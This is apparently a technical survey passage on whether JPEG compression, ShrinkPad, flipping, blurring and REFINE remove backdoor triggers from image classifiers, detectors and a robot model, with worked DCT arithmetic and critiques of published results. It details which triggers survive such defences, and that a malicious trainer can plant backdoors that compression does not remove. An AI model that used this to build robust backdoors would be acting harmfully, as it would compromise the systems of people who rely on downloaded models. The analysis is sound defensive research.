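Saving an image as a JPEG usually removes a trigger made of faint, fine detail. Bold patches, logos and real objects mostly survive, even at low quality settings. Like a blur, JPEG weakens fine detail the most. But it works by rounding, so a faint pattern can vanish completely while a somewhat stronger version of the same pattern survives.

### From pixels to a compressed file

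JPEG software first converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness value and two colour values. The brightness is a weighted average,

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

and the colour values record how far blue and red differ from it. People see less fine detail in colour than in brightness, so the software usually halves the width and height of the two colour layers. Each 2×2 group of pixels then shares one pair of colour values. This step alone can erase a checkerboard of single pixels that alternates between two colours of equal brightness.

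The software then cuts each layer into blocks of 8×8 pixels, subtracts 128 from every value to centre the range on zero, and applies the discrete cosine transform to each block separately, using 64 wave patterns. The strength, or coefficient, of the pattern with *u* half-waves from left to right and *v* from top to bottom is

$$S_{vu} = \frac{1}{4}\,C_u C_v \sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} s_{yx}\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

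where *s* is the pixel value in row *y* and column *x*, *C*₀ is 1/√2, and every other *C* is 1. The coefficient with *u* = *v* = 0 gives the average of the block, and the one with *u* = *v* = 7 belongs to the finest pattern.

Most of the loss comes from the next step. The software divides each coefficient by a step size *Q* and rounds the result to a whole number. To display the image, it multiplies that number by the step size again:

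$$q_{vu} = \text{round}\left(\frac{S_{vu}}{Q_{vu}}\right), \qquad R_{vu} = q_{vu}\,Q_{vu}$$

Any coefficient smaller than half its step becomes zero. The file stores the whole numbers in a compact form, which loses nothing further.

An annex to the JPEG standard, ISO/IEC's *Examples and guidelines* (1993), gives example tables of step sizes, based on the differences people can see. For brightness, the step is 16 for the average of the block and 99 for the finest pattern. The colour table is coarser, with a step of 99 for 51 of the 64 patterns.

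The quality setting scales the steps in these tables. In the most common software, quality 25 doubles the steps, 50 leaves them unchanged, 75 halves them, and 95 cuts them to about a tenth. The quality number is therefore not the percentage of the image's information that remains.

### Which patterns round to zero?

Suppose a trigger makes the pixels of a plain grey block alternately 5 grey levels brighter and 5 levels darker. The largest DCT coefficient of this checkerboard is about 33. At quality 50, JPEG divides that coefficient by a quantization step of 99 and rounds the result, 0.33, to zero. The pattern's smaller coefficients also round to zero, so the block decompresses to plain grey.

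A trigger that brightens every pixel in a block by 5 levels survives compression. Its only nonzero DCT coefficient is 40, which is 2.5 times the quantization step of 16. Quantization rounds this to 2 or 3 steps, so the block comes out 4 or 6 levels brighter.

The table adds a checkerboard of two-pixel squares, lined up with the block. The rounded values are for the largest coefficient of each pattern.

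| Pattern (5 grey levels) | Largest coefficient | Step and rounded value, quality 50 | Step and rounded value, quality 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift | 40 | 16, rounds to 2 or 3 | 8, rounds to 5 |
| Two-pixel checkerboard | 23.6 | 29, rounds to 1 | 15, rounds to 2 |
| One-pixel checkerboard | 32.8 | 99, rounds to 0 | 50, rounds to 1 |

At quality 75, even the finest pattern survives on a plain background, and its main coefficient grows from 33 to 50. ISO/IEC notes that halving the quantization steps usually makes the result nearly indistinguishable from the original image, so compression too mild for people to notice can leave in place a trigger that is just as hard to see.

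In a real photograph, JPEG rounds the sum of the image's and the trigger's coefficients. If the image contributes 20 at the finest frequency, the total with the trigger is about 53, which rounds up to one step, or 99. Without the trigger, the 20 would round to zero, so compression triples the trigger's effect at that frequency. If the image contributes −20 instead, the total is about 13, which rounds to zero, and the trigger disappears. A faint trigger can therefore survive in scattered blocks, mainly those with a lot of texture, while smooth areas lose it.

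The calculation does not explain every result. The fine checkerboard in Yang and colleagues' attack changes pixels by 10 levels, so its main coefficient is about 66 and, on a plain block, would round to one step rather than to zero even at quality 50. Yet the milder compression at quality 85 defeated the attack.

JPEG compression is much less likely to remove a high-contrast patch. A white 3×3 square in the corner of a block with a grey value of 100 is 155 levels brighter than the rest of the block. Its lowest-frequency coefficients are between 174 and 217, while their quantization steps at quality 50 are only 11 to 16. At quality 20, the steps are two and a half times as large, but these coefficients are still four to seven times the step size. The edges of the square blur, but a bright spot remains in the corner.

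### Compression at test time

*Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2022) has the broadest comparison of compression formats. It tested ordinary attacks as a baseline for an enhanced attack, using CIFAR-10 and 224-pixel-wide photographs of 100 people from VGGFace. The three triggers were a random noise pattern, the word "TEST", and TrojanNN, a pattern that the attacker calculates from the network itself to strongly activate chosen neurons.

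Besides JPEG, they tried JPEG2000, which uses wavelets instead of the cosine transform, and WebP, which uses a compression method from a video format. JPEG and WebP ran at quality 50. JPEG2000 ran at 30 on a different scale, where higher numbers mean more compression. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Trigger and dataset | Uncompressed | JPEG | JPEG2000 | WebP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
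| Noise, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 6.6% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| "TEST", CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| TrojanNN, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 54.7% | 79.8% | 75.4% |
| Noise, VGGFace | 100% | 11.5% | 14.6% | 12.9% |
| "TEST", VGGFace | 99.8% | 96.1% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| TrojanNN, VGGFace | 99.8% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 96.3% |

Xue and colleagues write in their abstract that compression reduces the ASR of common backdoor attacks to below 10%. Only three of these 18 results are below 10%, all for the noise trigger on CIFAR-10. With the word "TEST" as the trigger, the ASR stayed at or above 85% in every format.

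The format usually mattered much less than the trigger. The main exception was TrojanNN on CIFAR-10, where JPEG reduced the ASR about 20 points further than the other two formats. Each format was tested at only one setting, so this difference may just reflect stronger compression by JPEG.

Even the noise trigger, with an ASR of 11% to 15%, probably still worked on some of the faces. The network recognised over 96% of clean faces, and its mistakes could fall on any of 99 wrong names, so ordinary errors would rarely produce the attacker's chosen name unless compression made the faces much harder to recognise. On a ten-class dataset, such errors might explain an ASR of a few percent.

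TrojanNN survived much better on the faces than on CIFAR-10, probably because the face images are larger. A JPEG block is always 8 pixels wide, which is a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but only 1/28 of the width of a face image. If the trigger grows with the image, it changes more gradually within each block, which shifts its strength into coefficients with smaller quantization steps. The two tests also used different networks and poisoning rates, so image size may not be the only cause.

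Xue and colleagues measured clean accuracy only on uncompressed images, so these results do not show how much the defence would reduce it. They also do not report poisoned accuracy.

### Compression before training

In the tests above, the network learned the trigger from sharp images and was then tested on a compressed version of it. Compression can also happen before training. An attacker who contributes poisoned images to a public dataset may not control how the host stores them. If the host's JPEG files no longer contain the trigger, the network cannot learn it.

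Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, found that many attacks with invisible triggers fail when all the training images, both poisoned and ordinary, and the triggered test images are compressed. All images were 64 pixels wide, and JPEG compression reduced the traffic sign images to about a twelfth of their uncompressed size. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rate (ASR) among four types of network. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, divided here into eight classes.

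| Trigger | Share of images poisoned | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 5% | 10.8–11.4% | 14.2–30.0% | 26.4–31.4% |
| BppAttack | 20% | 13.0–43.9% | 24.4–43.2% | 30.2–35.2% |
| WaNet | 10% | 17.4–73.3% | 58.6–73.3% | 76.4–86.3% |

FTrojan failed almost completely on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of about 11%. A network without a backdoor would score 10% if the test included images of the target class. FTrojan puts its pattern in the colour channels, which JPEG compresses most heavily. BppAttack's dithering also produces faint, fine detail.

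WaNet was more robust, probably because its smooth warp moves whole edges instead of adding fine texture. But its attack success rate on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the network: it was 73.3% with ResNet-18 and 17.4% with MobileNetV2, a smaller network designed for phones. That makes it hard to predict from the trigger alone whether an attack will survive JPEG compression.

Li, Chen and Chen attribute the failures to the loss of high frequencies. Removing high-frequency components directly from triggered test images also lowered the ASR substantially, which supports this explanation. Other compression methods caused failures too. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, FTrojan's ASR was between 11.9% and 13.1% after compression with JPEG2000, BPG (another conventional format), and three methods based on neural networks.

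Sleeper Agent and Narcissus, two attacks that keep the correct labels, also did poorly. After one of the neural compression methods, their ASRs on traffic signs were 10.0% and 17.3%, respectively. Both attacks make small, carefully calculated changes to the image, which compression can easily disturb.

When the trigger disappears but the wrong label remains, the poisoned image becomes an ordinary mislabelled training image. This may explain why some of the backdoored networks were less accurate on clean images. On compressed CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 reached 91.7% without a backdoor, 85.3% with BppAttack and 80.6% with WaNet. The pattern varied across networks, and MobileNetV2 lost little or no accuracy.

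People who train their own networks can use this result by compressing all the training images first. Accuracy seems to drop only modestly when the network trains on compressed images from the start. Without a backdoor, the four networks reached clean accuracies of 90.9% to 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and 95.0% to 98.3% on traffic signs.

A second round of JPEG compression reduced clean accuracy more. On traffic signs, the loss was 6.4 to 9.1 percentage points at quality 50 and 2.3 to 6.3 points at quality 75, across three versions of attacks that had survived the first round. One was FTrojan, with its images specially encoded so that the trigger survived storage. A second compression lowered its ASR from 89.3% to 25.6% at quality 90, 17.9% at quality 75 and 10.8% at quality 50.

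Someone who buys or downloads a trained network gets no such protection. A malicious trainer can train on uncompressed images and plant the backdoor as usual, so the user can apply compression only to test images.

### Encoders, object detectors and robots

Tests from 2026 extend beyond small image classifiers and mostly use easily visible triggers. They give little reason to rely on JPEG against such triggers.

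Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, detect triggers in images given to pretrained vision encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers that other networks can use. Their method gradually hides more of an image and checks for a sudden jump in the encoder's output. They tested whether it still worked on JPEG images with qualities from 100 down to 20. Because they tested how JPEG affects the detector, their results provide only indirect evidence about JPEG as a defence.

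One of the encoders tested in *BackdoorIDS* had a backdoor triggered by a white 10×10 patch in a 32×32 image. Detection remained stable until JPEG quality fell to 20, where the method missed slightly more triggered images. The attack success rate did not rise, and *BackdoorIDS* attributes the misses to triggers that no longer worked. Since detection depends on the trigger affecting the encoder, the patch apparently still worked on most images even at quality 20.

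The other backdoor, BadCLIP, uses a 32×32 patch in the middle of a 224-pixel image, with a pattern optimised for the attack. Detection failed completely below quality 40. The trigger may have stopped working, leaving nothing to detect, or it may still have worked but gone unnoticed. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss of fine detail in high-resolution images. The patch's pattern may also contribute, because an optimised pattern can contain much more fine detail than a plain white square.

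Object detectors draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. In *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), a coloured square on an object makes the detector either give the object the attacker's label or miss it. The attacker controls the training and can show the detector the square in different positions and sizes.

At JPEG quality 25, the mislabelling attack still had an ASR above 60% on both detectors tested, FCOS and DINO, compared with above 90% without compression in the main experiments. The detectors correctly labelled fewer than 45% of the triggered objects at quality 25. Dunnett and colleagues found no setting that greatly reduced the ASR without also seriously reducing the detectors' accuracy on clean images. The disappearance attack was similarly hard to stop.

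The most resistant trigger was a blue mug. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. When the mug appears in the scene, the robot fails at its task. The table gives the JPEG test results, which match those for the study's simulated robot tasks at full quality.

| JPEG quality | Task success without the mug | ASR |
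|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| 80 | 92.0% | 93.3% |
| 60 | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| 40 | 91.5% | 89.4% |
| 20 | 90.8% | 87.5% |

Compression at quality 80 caused most of the loss in task success but lowered the attack success rate by only two points. Even at quality 20, the attack worked in most cases, and the robot lost 4.2 points of task success.

The ASR in this study has an unusual definition, because the attacker wants the robot to fail and does not choose a label. Zhou and colleagues calculate it as

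$$\text{ASR} = \min\left(1,\ \left(1 - \frac{B_{\text{mug}}}{N_{\text{mug}}}\right)\frac{B_{\text{none}}}{N_{\text{none}}}\right)$$

where *B* is the task success rate of the backdoored model and *N* that of a normal model, each with or without the mug. The second fraction falls when compression makes the backdoored robot worse at ordinary tasks, even if the mug is as effective as before. If the normal model's rates in the formula come from uncompressed images, this accounts for roughly half of the drop from 95.3% to 87.5%. The trigger itself may therefore have weakened even less than the table suggests.

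Zhou and colleagues think that the model responds to the mug as an object rather than to fragile image details. They did not test this separately, but the mug's survival is unsurprising given how JPEG works. A mug is a fairly large area of one colour with a clear outline, so much of its signal is in the coefficients that JPEG preserves best. Compression strong enough to hide the mug would probably also hide the objects that the robot has to handle.

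## How much accuracy on clean images is lost?

Published losses of clean accuracy range from zero to 85 percentage points. The transformation and the kind of image explain part of that range. The largest losses probably also depend on experimental details that the papers leave out.

The table below covers networks that were not retrained for the transformation. Qiu and colleagues measured Flip and ShrinkPad-4 on their eight backdoored networks. The *REFINE* study by Chen and colleagues and the study by Miah and Bi both tested ShrinkPad without stating how many pixels it removed. The last three rows come from *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, September 2026), a study of adversarial examples that included no backdoors. Where a study tested several networks on a dataset, the row gives their average. The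 losses are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Transformation | Dataset | Usual width (pixels) | Before | After | Points lost | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 92.5% | 91.9% | 0.6 | Li and colleagues |
| Flip | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 87.6% | 85.0% | 2.6 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Flip | PubFig | 224 | 95.8% | 92.3% | 3.5 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Flip | GTSRB | 32 | 96.0% | 53.5% | 42.5 | Qiu and colleagues |
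| ShrinkPad-4 | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 92.5% | 89.2% | 3.3 | Li and colleagues |
| ShrinkPad-4 | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | Qiu and colleagues |
| ShrinkPad-4 | PubFig | 224 | 95.8% | 95.0% | 0.8 | Qiu and colleagues |
| ShrinkPad-4 | GTSRB | 32 | 96.0% | 94.5% | 1.5 | Qiu and colleagues |
| ShrinkPad, size not stated | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 91.9% | 85.6% | 6.2 | Chen and colleagues |
| ShrinkPad, size not stated | ImageNet, 50 classes | 224 | 67.5% | 63.8% | 3.6 | Chen and colleagues |
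| ShrinkPad, size not stated | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 93.3% | 69.6% | 23.7 | Miah and Bi |
| ShrinkPad, size not stated | Fashion-MNIST | 28 | 93.7% | 28.1% | 65.6 | Miah and Bi |
| ShrinkPad, size not stated | GTSRB | 32 | 93.3% | 8.2% | 85.1 | Miah and Bi |
| Gaussian blur, width 1 | Tiny-ImageNet, enlarged | 224 | 100% | 74.0% | 26.0 | Mukta and colleagues |
| JPEG, quality 75 | Tiny-ImageNet, enlarged | 224 | 100% | 84.2% | 15.8 | Mukta and colleagues |
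| Halving and enlarging | Tiny-ImageNet, enlarged | 224 | 100% | 73.4% | 26.6 | Mukta and colleagues |

### Mirrored traffic signs

Flipping images usually reduces clean accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, four of the five networks lost two percentage points or less. The fifth, which had a square trigger, fell from 88.0% to 77.5%. Qiu and colleagues do not discuss the difference. Perhaps that network had seen fewer mirrored images in training.

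The traffic-sign network's accuracy on clean images fell from 96.0% to 53.5% when they were mirrored. Eight of the 43 classes in GTSRB form left-right pairs, such as "keep left" and "keep right". Mirroring turns one sign in a pair into the other, so even a correct classification of the mirrored image doesn't match the original label.

Those eight classes are probably too few to explain the whole loss. Speed limit signs may account for much of the rest. A mirrored "30" is not another valid sign, but the network could still misclassify it because it wasn't trained on backwards digits.

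Flip can produce the attacker's label by itself. The target in this test was "turn right ahead", and a mirrored "turn left ahead" sign looks the same. This must have been rare in the sample, because the ASR after Flip was 0.5%, or one image in 200. A defender could swap the paired labels back after classification, but that would not help with the digits.

### Four pixels on small and large images

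ShrinkPad-4 shortens each side of an image by 4 pixels and fills the rest of the frame with black. On a 32-pixel image, this takes 12.5% off each side and turns 23% of the frame black, compared with 1.8% and 3.5% on a 224-pixel image. A frog 20 pixels wide in the small image shrinks to 17.5 pixels, while a frog that fills the same share of the large image shrinks from 140 pixels to 137.5.

The face results fit this. With ShrinkPad-4, one PubFig network stayed at 96.0% and the other fell from 95.5% to 94.0%, while the CIFAR-10 networks lost between 4.5 and 25 points. With 200 images per test, an accuracy of 96% has a margin of error of about three points, so the 1.5-point drop could be due to chance. Qiu and colleagues do not state the size of their face images, though 224 pixels is usual for the type of network they used.

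But image size can't be the only reason. The traffic signs are small too, and ShrinkPad-4 lowered accuracy on them by only 1.5 points. The face network with the watermark backdoor lost just half a point under much stronger shrinking, from random resizing and padding that can reduce a picture to 80% of its width. That network seems to tolerate smaller faces in general.

Other functions from the same search give a better comparison. A median filter with a fixed 5×5 window, combined with brightening, lowered accuracy by 8 and 11 points on two CIFAR-10 networks and by 2 points on the faces. The random affine transformation, whose limits grow with the image, lowered it by 5.5 and 9.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 22 on the faces. The tasks and networks differ, but the results are roughly what one would expect if a fixed number of pixels matters less in a larger image.

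Chen and colleagues provide the closest comparison of image sizes because they use ResNet-18 on both datasets. Their seven attacks include "Physical", which is the enhanced attack, and BATT, which uses a rotation of the whole image as its trigger. They also include Adaptive-Patch, which is designed to make the network represent triggered and clean images similarly.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, ASR after | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, ASR after |
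|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 91.2% → 84.5% | 13.4% | 65.4% → 61.4% | 2.7% |
| Blended | 91.0% → 84.0% | 5.9% | 66.2% → 59.8% | 24.5% |
| WaNet | 91.2% → 84.5% | 34.8% | 67.1% → 59.4% | 40.1% |
| Physical | 93.8% → 90.1% | 13.7% | 71.6% → 71.8% | 56.7% |
| BATT | 92.5% → 86.1% | 100% | 67.8% → 70.4% | 100% |
| Label-consistent | 92.1% → 85.9% | 9.6% | 67.4% → 61.5% | 0.9% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 91.3% → 84.4% | 9.3% | 66.8% → 62.4% | 6.4% |

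The average loss was smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but the Physical and BATT networks account for most of the difference. Without them, the average loss is 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.6 on ImageNet. This gap is surprisingly small if ShrinkPad removed four pixels in both cases.

The *BadNets* result also casts doubt on whether the ImageNet test used a four-pixel setting. The trigger was a 20×20 square, which ShrinkPad-4 could move by only about four pixels, so most of it would still have covered its original position. Yet the ASR fell to 2.7%. A larger setting would explain both the low ASR and the loss of accuracy, although a finely patterned square might also fail after a small shift.

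The Physical networks probably did well because they had trained on transformed images. When Li and colleagues tested the enhanced attack, they transformed the clean training images as well as the poisoned ones, so that the black border would not accidentally become a second trigger. This training helps a network stay accurate under ShrinkPad, and if the attacker also transforms the triggered images, it helps the backdoor keep working too. Good accuracy under ShrinkPad is therefore no evidence that ShrinkPad has disabled a backdoor in a downloaded network. The gain of 2.6 points on the BATT network is harder to explain, and Chen and colleagues do not offer an explanation.

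### Blur, JPEG and resizing at 224 pixels

Fixed filters should reduce accuracy less on large photographs, but the evidence is mixed. In Yang and colleagues' tests on 100 ImageNet classes, a 3×3 blur of width 1 lowered accuracy by about two points, though the networks may have been trained on blurred images. Mukta and colleagues used an already trained network and found much larger losses.

One study of small networks for devices such as cameras tested whether simple preprocessing could undo an adversarial attack on three networks with standard ImageNet training. It reports accuracy on clean images after preprocessing for only one of the three, EfficientNetB0.

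| Operation | Mild setting | Middle setting | Strong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, width 0.5, 1 or 2 | 91.8% | 74.0% | 63.2% |
| JPEG, quality 90, 75 or 50 | 91.0% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Median filter, 3×3 or 5×5 | 79.4% | – | 55.2% |
| Shrinking to 75% or 50%, then enlarging | 83.0% | – | 73.4% |

Mukta and colleagues measured these figures on 500 images selected because all three networks initially classified them correctly, so accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall. On a full test set, a transformation also corrects some wrong answers. For example, if a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and a blur spoils a tenth of the right answers and corrects a tenth of the wrong ones, accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. If only the 80 correctly classified images are tested, the same blur lowers accuracy by ten points instead of six.

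The selection could also have the opposite effect. Images that three networks all classify correctly are probably easier than average, and may be more likely to be classified correctly after blurring. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

The test images are also unusual, because Tiny-ImageNet pictures are normally 64 pixels wide and someone must have enlarged them to 224. Halving them to 112 pixels still leaves them larger than the originals and should remove little real detail, yet accuracy fell by 26.6 points. EfficientNetB0 may depend on the exact texture of the enlarged pictures, or something else in the set-up may have made it fragile. Mukta and colleagues had trouble with this network's built-in input scaling, which gave the same image-quality score for every defence, and they left those scores out of their comparison.

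The accuracy lost to a 5×5 median filter can depend heavily on the task and network. The filter lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy by 44.8 points, but the filter and brightening together lowered the accuracy of Qiu and colleagues' face network by only 2 points. The face network distinguished 83 people and had trained on photographs from the same collection, while EfficientNetB0 chose among 1,000 classes and had not trained on the enlarged pictures.

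When a defense repairs the image after transforming it, the accuracy loss is not consistently smaller on larger images. In the *REFINE* tests, ZIP reduced clean accuracy by an average of 10.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 on ImageNet. BDMAE, the method from *Mask and Restore*, hides parts of the image and uses another network to fill them in. It reduced accuracy by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on ImageNet.

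### Why did ShrinkPad do so badly in the 2026 benchmark?

Miah and Bi tested ShrinkPad on ten backdoored networks for each of three datasets. Average clean accuracy was 69.6% on CIFAR-10, 28.1% on Fashion-MNIST and 8.2% on GTSRB, where random guessing among 43 traffic sign classes would give 2.3%.

Two other 2026 studies, *SemPurify* and *Beyond Small Patches*, also reported accuracy losses for ShrinkPad on CIFAR-10, of 30 and 21 points. The traffic-sign result is the outlier, since Qiu and colleagues' network kept 94.5% accuracy with ShrinkPad-4 on the same dataset. In the 2026 benchmark, accuracy with ShrinkPad was between 5.0% and 12.2% on all ten traffic-sign networks, so one badly trained network cannot be the cause. The same networks averaged 93.3% without a defence and 92.9% with ZIP, so they were not generally faulty either.

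The amount of padding is a likely cause of ShrinkPad's poor accuracy. Miah and Bi blame the method's reliance on padding but do not state how much they used. Shrinking a 32×32 image by 16 pixels in each dimension, for instance, would leave the picture filling only a quarter of the frame.

The way the code handles normalisation could also cause losses this large. Before an image reaches the network, software usually subtracts the average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation. With the usual CIFAR-10 settings, black becomes about −2 and zero is mid-grey. If the code adds a border of zeros after this step, the border is grey instead of black. If the code skips the step for transformed images, every pixel reaches the network on the wrong scale, which could ruin its accuracy on any dataset.

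Fashion-MNIST images already have a black background, so a correct black border would be invisible, and ShrinkPad would only shrink and move each item of clothing. The black border is therefore an unlikely cause of a 66-point loss. A grey border would be visible and could lower accuracy, as could heavy shrinking.

The loss also depends on how the network was trained. Li and colleagues used random cropping, so their networks had already been trained on pictures shifted by up to four pixels, with black strips at the edges. The main change that ShrinkPad-4 added was to make the object smaller. A network trained only on centred clothes or signs could lose much more accuracy.

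Miah and Bi's paper does not document the pad size, the normalisation or the training augmentation, so the cause remains unknown. A loss of 85 points on traffic signs looks more like a mismatch between the transformed images and the networks, or a very large pad, than the normal effect of removing four pixels. Until the cause is known, the benchmark is poor evidence of how much accuracy a carefully configured ShrinkPad loses. It also makes newer defences look better than they might if compared with a well-configured ShrinkPad.

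### A low ASR from a broken classifier

The traffic-sign results show why a low ASR can be of little use. ShrinkPad reduced the average ASR from 87.6% to 17.3%, but poisoned accuracy was only 5.6%, so roughly three quarters of the triggered signs got neither the attacker's label nor the right one. This does little for the car in Ahlers and colleagues' example, which has to know what the sign says.

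In Miah and Bi's table, ShrinkPad has a lower average attack success rate (ASR) on GTSRB than their own method with Real-ESRGAN, 17.3% against 20.0%, although they write that their method has the lowest. Their method has higher accuracy than ShrinkPad on both poisoned images (68.0%) and clean images (82.6%).

The clearest case is the Blended attack on traffic signs. After ShrinkPad, its ASR was 0.7%, the lowest of any defence, but clean accuracy and poisoned accuracy were both 5.5%. Because the network failed equally often with and without the trigger, the low ASR is not evidence that the transformation removed the trigger in particular.

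Even the remaining 17.3% is ambiguous. A network that can no longer recognize its input may assign most images to a few labels, and one of them may be the attacker's target. Counting how many clean images get the target label after ShrinkPad would help to distinguish this from a trigger that still works, but Miah and Bi do not report that number. The ASR ranged from 0% for SIG to 52.4% for LIRA, an attack that learns a faint, separate change for each image.

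The attack success rate can remain high even when a transformation leaves the classifier with very low clean accuracy. On the Fashion-MNIST network with the BppAttack backdoor, ShrinkPad left clean accuracy at 7.0% and the attack success rate at 100%.

### Does a stronger transformation have to cost accuracy?

Chen and colleagues tested the trade-off between security and accuracy by attacking CIFAR-10 with the *BadNets* patch and increasing ShrinkPad's padding step by step. Both ASR and clean accuracy fell as the padding grew, and plots of the network's internal features showed clean images moving away from their original positions. Increasing the share of the image that BDMAE hides also lowered both ASR and clean accuracy.

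Their explanation, that a defence with no information about the trigger has to disturb everything, is plausible as a general tendency but not as a strict rule. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, removing one pixel reduced accuracy slightly more than removing four.

Chen and colleagues support the argument with a theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(x) - F(\tilde{x})\rVert_2 \;\le\; 2\alpha\sqrt{K}\;W_1(\mu,\tilde{\mu})$$

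*x* is an image and *x̃* is its transformed version. *F* gives the network's probabilities for the *K* labels, so the left side is the average change in the predictions. *μ* and *μ̃* are the distributions of the network's features over all the images before and after the transformation. In the proof, these features are the *K* scores that the network converts into probabilities. The Wasserstein distance *W*₁ is the smallest average distance the features must move to turn *μ* into *μ̃*. The factor *α* measures how strongly the original image determines the transformed one.

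The intended reading is that a transformation that hardly changes the features of triggered images can hardly change the predictions, so the model still predicts the attacker's label. On this reading, a defence has to change the features substantially.

The inequality is false as stated, though, because *W*₁ compares the distributions of features before and after the transformation without tracking which image produced which feature. For example, a test set could contain two equally likely images, a "keep left" sign and its exact mirror image, "keep right". Flip swaps them, so the set of features stays the same and *W*₁ is zero. With two images, *α* is 2, and the right side of the inequality is zero. But both predictions change, and if the network assigns each one probability 1, the left side is √2.

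The mistake is in a step of the proof that selects the labels whose probabilities rise and fall most. These labels depend on the particular pair of images, but the proof treats them as fixed and averages over the original and transformed images separately.

A simpler statement does hold. Converting scores into probabilities never increases the distance between two sets of scores, so for each image

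$$\lVert F(x)-F(\tilde{x})\rVert_2 \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(\tilde{x})\rVert_2$$

where *f* gives the scores. This rescues the basic idea that predictions cannot change much unless the features of the same image change.

Even the corrected version gives only an upper limit on how much the prediction can change. A large change in the features allows but does not guarantee a large change in the prediction, and the new label could be wrong too. The formula does not include the true label, so it cannot be used to determine how clean accuracy changes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem gives no guarantee for clean images.

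The theorem also does not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, because a transformation could greatly change the features of triggered images while barely changing those of clean images. Flipping came close to this for the corner patch in Li and colleagues' tests. The evidence for a trade-off comes from experiments, and the severity of the trade-off depends on the trigger.

*REFINE* tries to avoid the trade-off by shuffling the classifier's labels, so that the output for "cat" might now stand for "truck". It then trains a second network to redraw every incoming image so that the backdoored classifier gives the right answer under the shuffled labels. A redrawn truck no longer has to look like a truck to the classifier, so the second network can change the image much more.

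With this method, the attack success rate was at most 1.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.7% on ImageNet across the seven attacks. Clean accuracy fell by at most three points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it rose for only three of the seven networks and fell by 4.5 points for the network backdoored with the Physical attack, although Chen and colleagues write that it improves on this dataset.

An experiment without the shuffled labels gives some support to their explanation. Against the *BadNets* patch on CIFAR-10, the redrawing network alone kept clean accuracy at 91.2% but left an ASR of 70.8%. Adding the shuffled labels lowered clean accuracy to 90.9% and ASR to 0.7%. It also lowered WaNet's ASR from 99.5% to 0.9%. The Physical attack was an exception, with an ASR of only 1.6% even without the shuffled labels.

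Training the redrawing network took about 37 minutes on CIFAR-10 and required clean images, though not their labels. With only a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy dropped from 92.3% to 83.9%. The standard version also needs access to the classifier's weights. For a classifier behind a web service, Chen and colleagues trained a copy from its probability scores, then used the copy to train the redrawing network. That kept the ASR below 4% and clean accuracy between 87% and 90%, but this approach would not work with a service that returns only a label.

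## Which triggers still work after the transformation?

Some triggers survive ShrinkPad even though they weren't designed to. An attacker who expects the defence can do much better. One patch prepared for Flip and ShrinkPad kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% under both. Triggers tend to survive some image changes and fail under others, and a defender can use this difference to detect them, though recent retests of this method have had discouraging results.

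### Seven attacks that made no allowance for ShrinkPad

In February 2026, Ahlers and colleagues tested ShrinkPad on 21 backdoored networks. They planted each of seven attacks in two networks trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on traffic signs. Besides familiar attacks, they used Blind, which tampers with the training code, and Input-Aware, which generates a different trigger for each image. The table gives poisoned accuracy after ShrinkPad and, in brackets, the network's clean accuracy without a defence.

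| Attack | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-34 | GTSRB, PreActResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 67.4% (91.9%) | 64.2% (92.5%) | 27.1% (96.1%) |
| Blended | 33.8% (93.6%) | 37.6% (94.0%) | 4.1% (97.1%) |
| Blind | 26.9% (80.2%) | 48.6% (89.4%) | 33.7% (57.3%) |
| BppAttack | 75.9% (91.1%) | 65.5% (92.2%) | 28.2% (96.8%) |
| FTrojan | 78.9% (93.6%) | 78.1% (93.6%) | 91.7% (98.1%) |
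| Input-Aware | 62.4% (91.3%) | 59.4% (91.6%) | 58.5% (97.5%) |
| WaNet | 65.6% (91.2%) | 49.7% (90.2%) | 41.7% (96.8%) |
| Average | 58.7% | 57.6% | 40.7% |

ShrinkPad worked best against FTrojan on all three networks. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that such triggers are highly sensitive to resizing. This makes sense because the attack strengthens particular frequencies, and shrinking an image shortens every wave in it while interpolation weakens the high frequencies.

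The Blended overlay was much harder to remove. It covers the whole picture, so most of it still overlaps its old position after shifting a few pixels. On traffic signs, only 4.1% of the triggered images were assigned their true label.

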